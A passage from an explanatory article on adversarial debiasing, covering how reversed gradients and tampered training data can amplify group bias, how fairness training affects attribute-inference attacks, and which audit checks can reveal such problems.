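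The finished model still doesn't take the attribute as an input, so a list of its inputs wouldn't reveal the amplification. The task head determines how much of the extra signal affects decisions, and it learns to use group information only if that helps predict the recorded label.

### Reversed-gradient face classifiers

Wang and colleagues reversed the adversary's gradient in adversarial debiasing to train classifiers with more bias than ordinary training produces. They used these classifiers to test their method of altering photographs. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training.

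| Data and label | Accuracy, ordinary → reversed | Parity gap, ordinary → reversed | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary → reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, smiling | 92.6% → 91.8% | 0.175 → 0.244 | 0.077 → 0.231 |
| CelebA, attractive | 82.4% → 82.2% | 0.502 → 0.555 | 0.568 → 0.722 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 95.6% → 95.7% | 0.179 → 0.204 | 0.530 → 0.620 |
| LFW, smiling | 90.4% → 90.1% | 0.335 → 0.367 | 0.147 → 0.226 |
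| LFW, wavy hair | 78.7% → 77.6% | 0.171 → 0.272 | 0.155 → 0.369 |
| LFW, young | 83.8% → 83.7% | 0.351 → 0.500 | 0.552 → 0.838 |

Both gaps widened in all six tests, while accuracy hardly changed in most of them. For "young", the loss was about three more mistakes in roughly 3,600 test photographs. Only the drop in accuracy for smiling on CelebA is clearly larger than sampling error. The figures have no error bars, so the exact increases in the gaps are uncertain.

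Wang and colleagues also made biased classifiers by flipping some of the training labels. The resulting gaps were about as large as those from reversed gradients, but accuracy fell further in five of the six tests. So a drop in accuracy is an even less reliable sign of a reversed gradient than of flipped labels.

### Why accuracy checks miss it

When base rates differ, group membership helps predict the label, so a network with few other useful features can lower its task loss by relying more on the group. Test data from the same source contain the same correlation, so this can also raise test accuracy. Accuracy is more informative on test data without the correlation. Han and colleagues used such data, a set of tweets, and found that suppressing dialect made the model more accurate.

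Small changes near a model's cut-off also have little effect on accuracy. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose estimated probability of repaying is at least 50%, and its estimates are correct. Group A has 10,000 applicants, with 100 in each percentage point near the cut-off. If a stronger group signal in effect lowers A's cut-off to 45%, the lender approves 500 more people. On average 47.5% of them will repay, so approving them causes only 25 more errors than refusing them. The group's approval rate rises by five points, while accuracy falls by a quarter of a point. If the signal also raised the cut-off to 55% for a similar group B, the approval gap would change by ten points in total, and overall accuracy would still be only a quarter of a point lower.

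Measuring accuracy separately for each group doesn't solve the problem, because one kind of error can replace another. The table shows how amplification could change the decisions of the invented lender from the first section.

| | Group A, before → after | Group B, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 48 → 54 of 60 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Approved, among those who would not | 8 → 14 of 40 | 7 → 2 of 70 |
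| Approved in all | 56 → 68 of 100 | 31 → 21 of 100 |
| Errors | 20 → 20 | 13 → 13 |

Accuracy stays at 80% in A and 87% in B. But the true positive rates, which were equal, are now 27 points apart, and the gap in approval rates has grown from 25 points to 47. A larger share of the lender's mistakes in A now comes from approving people who won't repay, and a larger share in B comes from refusing people who would.

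If the attribute and the label are unrelated, decisions may stay the same, but the representation is still riskier to share.

### Tampered training data

Amplification can happen even when the training code is correct. Liu and colleagues showed that tampering with part of the training data can make fair-representation methods encode more demographic information. They tested four methods on the Adult census data and German credit records. Only two use adversaries, and both come from Zhao, Coston and colleagues' work on conditional representations.

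Liu and colleagues altered 5% to 15% of the training data and found the attack effective even at 5%. After the attack, a new logistic regression could predict group membership from the representations with a lower loss. The gap in positive predictions between groups also widened in most settings, while task accuracy changed little. They conclude that a model's owner would struggle to detect the tampering from prediction performance alone.

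These experiments assume a worst case, in which the attacker knows everything about the model and can alter part of its data. Few outsiders could do this, but a company that buys prepared data relies on its supplier not to tamper with it.

Heavier tampering can be easier to notice. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, attacked ordinary classifiers and warn that such attacks can go undetected if nobody monitors outcomes by group. But when they added as many tampered records as genuine ones, accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points.

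Liu and colleagues propose defending fair representations by training on smaller batches, which according to their analysis forces an attacker to alter a larger share of the data. In their tests on the Adult data, smaller batches weakened the attack on three of the four methods. Their analysis also helps explain why adding noise to the gradients, which earlier researchers had used against a related attack, makes tampering harder. Both defences only reduce the attack's effect, so it still matters where the data came from and who could change them.

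### Amplifying bias on purpose

Deliberately biased models are useful for testing methods that reduce bias. Wang and colleagues' method narrowed the equalized-odds gap of the reversed-gradient "attractive" classifier from 0.722 to 0.054, slightly below the 0.062 it achieved on the ordinary classifier. For "wavy hair", it narrowed the reversed-gradient classifier's gap only from 0.369 to 0.251, still larger than the ordinary classifier's gap before treatment (0.155). Tests on ordinary classifiers alone would not have revealed this weakness, because the method reduced the ordinary "wavy hair" classifier's gap to 0.065.

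Auditors can test their procedures in the same way, by including a model with a known amount of amplified bias among the models they examine. If that model passes, the audit isn't sensitive enough. Auditors should label the biased model clearly and not use it for real decisions.

A biased model can also help to train a fairer one. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, use this idea when nobody has group labels. Their method amplifies bias without an attribute predictor, so it doesn't reverse an adversary's gradient. It works in two stages:

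1. Train a first model normally for a short time, then continue training it only on the examples it is most confident about. Confident predictions often rely on shortcuts that work for the majority, so this should make the model more biased.
2. Find the training examples that the first model gets wrong, and measure how strongly a small change in each example's features would change its loss. Train a second model that gives more weight to the examples with the largest values.

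A misclassified example has a weight of 1 + λk, where k is the size of the gradient with respect to that example's features, scaled between 0 and 1. All other examples have a weight of 1. λ sets the strength of the reweighting and is unrelated to any adversary.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on networks that use people's connections as well as their features. In one task, the networks again predicted the field of work of Pokec users, with region as the sensitive attribute. In one of the two Pokec samples, with one type of network, the parity gap fell from 3.6 points to 1.6 and the gap in true positive rates fell from 4.8 points to 1.7. Accuracy fell from 68.3% to 66.7%. These figures are averages of five runs, and the reduced gaps have standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points.

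The amplification stage's contribution is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues found that removing it made the final model fairer in most cases, and they left it out of their reported results for the other Pokec sample and for a set of credit-card records. On the credit-card records, with the same type of network, reweighting without amplification reduced the parity gap from 11.3 points to 4.9 with no loss of accuracy. A competing method that needs neither group labels nor deliberate amplification also came close on the first Pokec sample, with gaps of 1.8 points and an accuracy of 68.0%. The experiments therefore support giving more weight to misclassified examples but provide little evidence that making the first model more biased helps.

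### Reusing the attribute predictor

People can misuse the adversary even if the main model is fair. Combined with the encoder, it can estimate a person's group from an ordinary job application, photograph or message, including when that person chose not to disclose it.

A saved adversary's accuracy depends on when it was saved. After successful suppression, the adversary should be close to chance on the final representation, but a copy from the warm-up stage, used with the encoder from that stage, can be much more accurate. Models that engineers train to fill in missing labels or to test for leakage can also be much more accurate than the final adversary. If training amplified the attribute's signal, the encoder and adversary together form a system built specifically to detect the attribute.

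Such a predictor could defeat other protections. Parasurama and Sedoc's classifier, for example, could often infer gender from resumes without names or gendered words. A recruiter with a similar model could recover much of the information that anonymous hiring is meant to hide.

Wrong inferences can also cause harm, and they are common when a group is small. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people belong to a religious minority, and a predictor correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members. It identifies 450 members but also labels 950 other people as members, so about two thirds of the people it labels as members are not in the group.

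### Fairness training and attribute inference

Outsiders may be able to infer group membership without the original predictor by training their own on a model's outputs or features. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, studied whether fairness training makes this easier. They trained models to classify face photographs, using data in which one gender outnumbered the other nine to one, and then trained fairer versions, mainly by blending examples from the two groups. The table shows how often an attacker correctly inferred gender in a balanced test set, where guessing would be right half the time.

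| Photographs and attacker's input | Ordinary model | Fairer model | Both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, outputs | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| CelebA, features | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| UTKFace, outputs | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| UTKFace, features | 84.5% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| FairFace, outputs | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |
| FairFace, features | 68.3% | 67.8% | 73.6% |

An attacker with access only to the fairer model did worse than one with access only to the ordinary model. Fairness training provided some protection against attacks that used only the outputs, but it hardly affected the features, where the differences of about half a point are close to the variation between runs.

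An attacker with access to both the original model and the fairness-trained one did better than with either alone. Fairness training changes the two groups' scores in different ways, so the change in a person's score is a clue to their group. An attacker could obtain both sets of scores by recording a service's outputs before and after the company makes it fairer. Simply having two models to compare may explain part of the improvement, but the attack on outputs also became more accurate as the difference in fairness between the models grew. Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern with other fairness methods, including adversarial training.

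They suggest publishing results only from the fairer model, giving decisions without scores, or rounding the scores. They also tested differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one person's record. On CelebA, a strict setting reduced the accuracy of the attack using both models from 75.2% to 57.3% for outputs and from 87.6% to 67.1% for features. Stronger noise also made the models less accurate at their main task.

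Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, found that announcing that a model satisfies a fairness criterion can also help an attacker infer people's protected attributes. Their attacker knows everything in the training data except the protected attribute, as well as the model's decision about each person. The attacker first guesses each person's group using a separate model trained on similar people whose groups are known, and can then use the announced criterion to correct some of those guesses.

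For example, the first guesses might imply that the model approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If the company says the approval rates are equal, some guesses must be wrong. The attacker changes the guesses as little as possible, starting with the least certain, until the rates match.

When a method adjusted a finished model's decisions to achieve demographic parity, this correction to the guesses raised the accuracy of inferring race from 69.0% to 75.6% in Texas census data, and of inferring sex from 80.8% to 85.1% in the Adult data. The first guesses used only the other information about each person, not the model's decisions, so most of the accuracy came from that information. The correction helped more when the fairness requirement was stricter, and hardly at all for equal opportunity, which applies only to people with a particular true label.

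Ferry and colleagues' correction needs only the decisions and the fairness information, so it should also work on an adversarially trained model that meets a known criterion, though they did not test adversarial debiasing. They argue that differential privacy can't prevent the correction, which relies on group totals, not individual records. Keeping the fairness result secret doesn't help much either, since an attacker can estimate it.

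The two papers reach opposite conclusions because they consider different attackers. An attacker who sees only a model's output usually learns less about a person if the model is fairer. But a fairness guarantee gives additional information to an attacker who already has detailed records on everyone in the training data. A company can therefore reduce the risk by publishing its fairness results without releasing the model's decisions about identifiable people in the training data.

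### Checks that reveal amplification

A plainly trained model, with the same design and data but no adversary, provides a reference point for the first two checks.

| Check | Signs of a problem | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive and false negative rates for each group | Larger gaps than in the plainly trained model | Extra signal in h that the current task head ignores |
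| Leakage from h | New attackers predict the attribute better, or need fewer examples, than with the plainly trained model | Tampering that affected both models' data |
| Records of the training objective | A positive sign, two reversals, or an adversary loss that keeps falling | Tampered data, or records that don't match the released model |
| Control of the predictor's weights | Copies or uses with no recorded purpose | Predictors that outsiders train themselves |

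The comparison with a plainly trained model is necessary because ordinary training also puts group information into h. In Wang and colleagues' plots, a straight line could separate men from women in the features of both the ordinary blond-hair classifier and the deliberately biased ones. A test that only checks whether an attacker beats chance would flag all of these models. If attackers are already almost perfect on the plainly trained model, their accuracy can't rise much, so description length is a more sensitive measure.

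If someone may have tampered with the data, the plainly trained model needs to be trained on a separate, trusted dataset. Otherwise the tampering can affect both models and make the difference between them look small.

Records are useful only if they describe the model the company released. They should include the code, the sign and value of λ throughout training, the source of the data, and a digital fingerprint of the final weights. An auditor can then repeat part of the run and test the sign of the adversary's contribution to the encoder's update. With the adversary fixed, a small step along that contribution should raise the adversary's loss on the same batch. If the loss falls, the step is making the sensitive attribute easier to predict. This test can't detect tampered data, because the sign would still be correct.

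An outside auditor who can see only a model's decisions can compare error rates across groups. Testing whether the representation h leaks the sensitive attribute requires access to h, and checking the training objective requires the training records. A company can provide both under supervision without handing over the model's weights.

The simplest way to control the predictor is to delete it after training and testing. Deletion has to include warm-up copies, backups and the attackers from leakage tests. If the company needs to repeat a test later and may lawfully keep the labels, it can train new attackers then. The company should store any predictor it keeps separately from the main model, limit access to named people and record every use.
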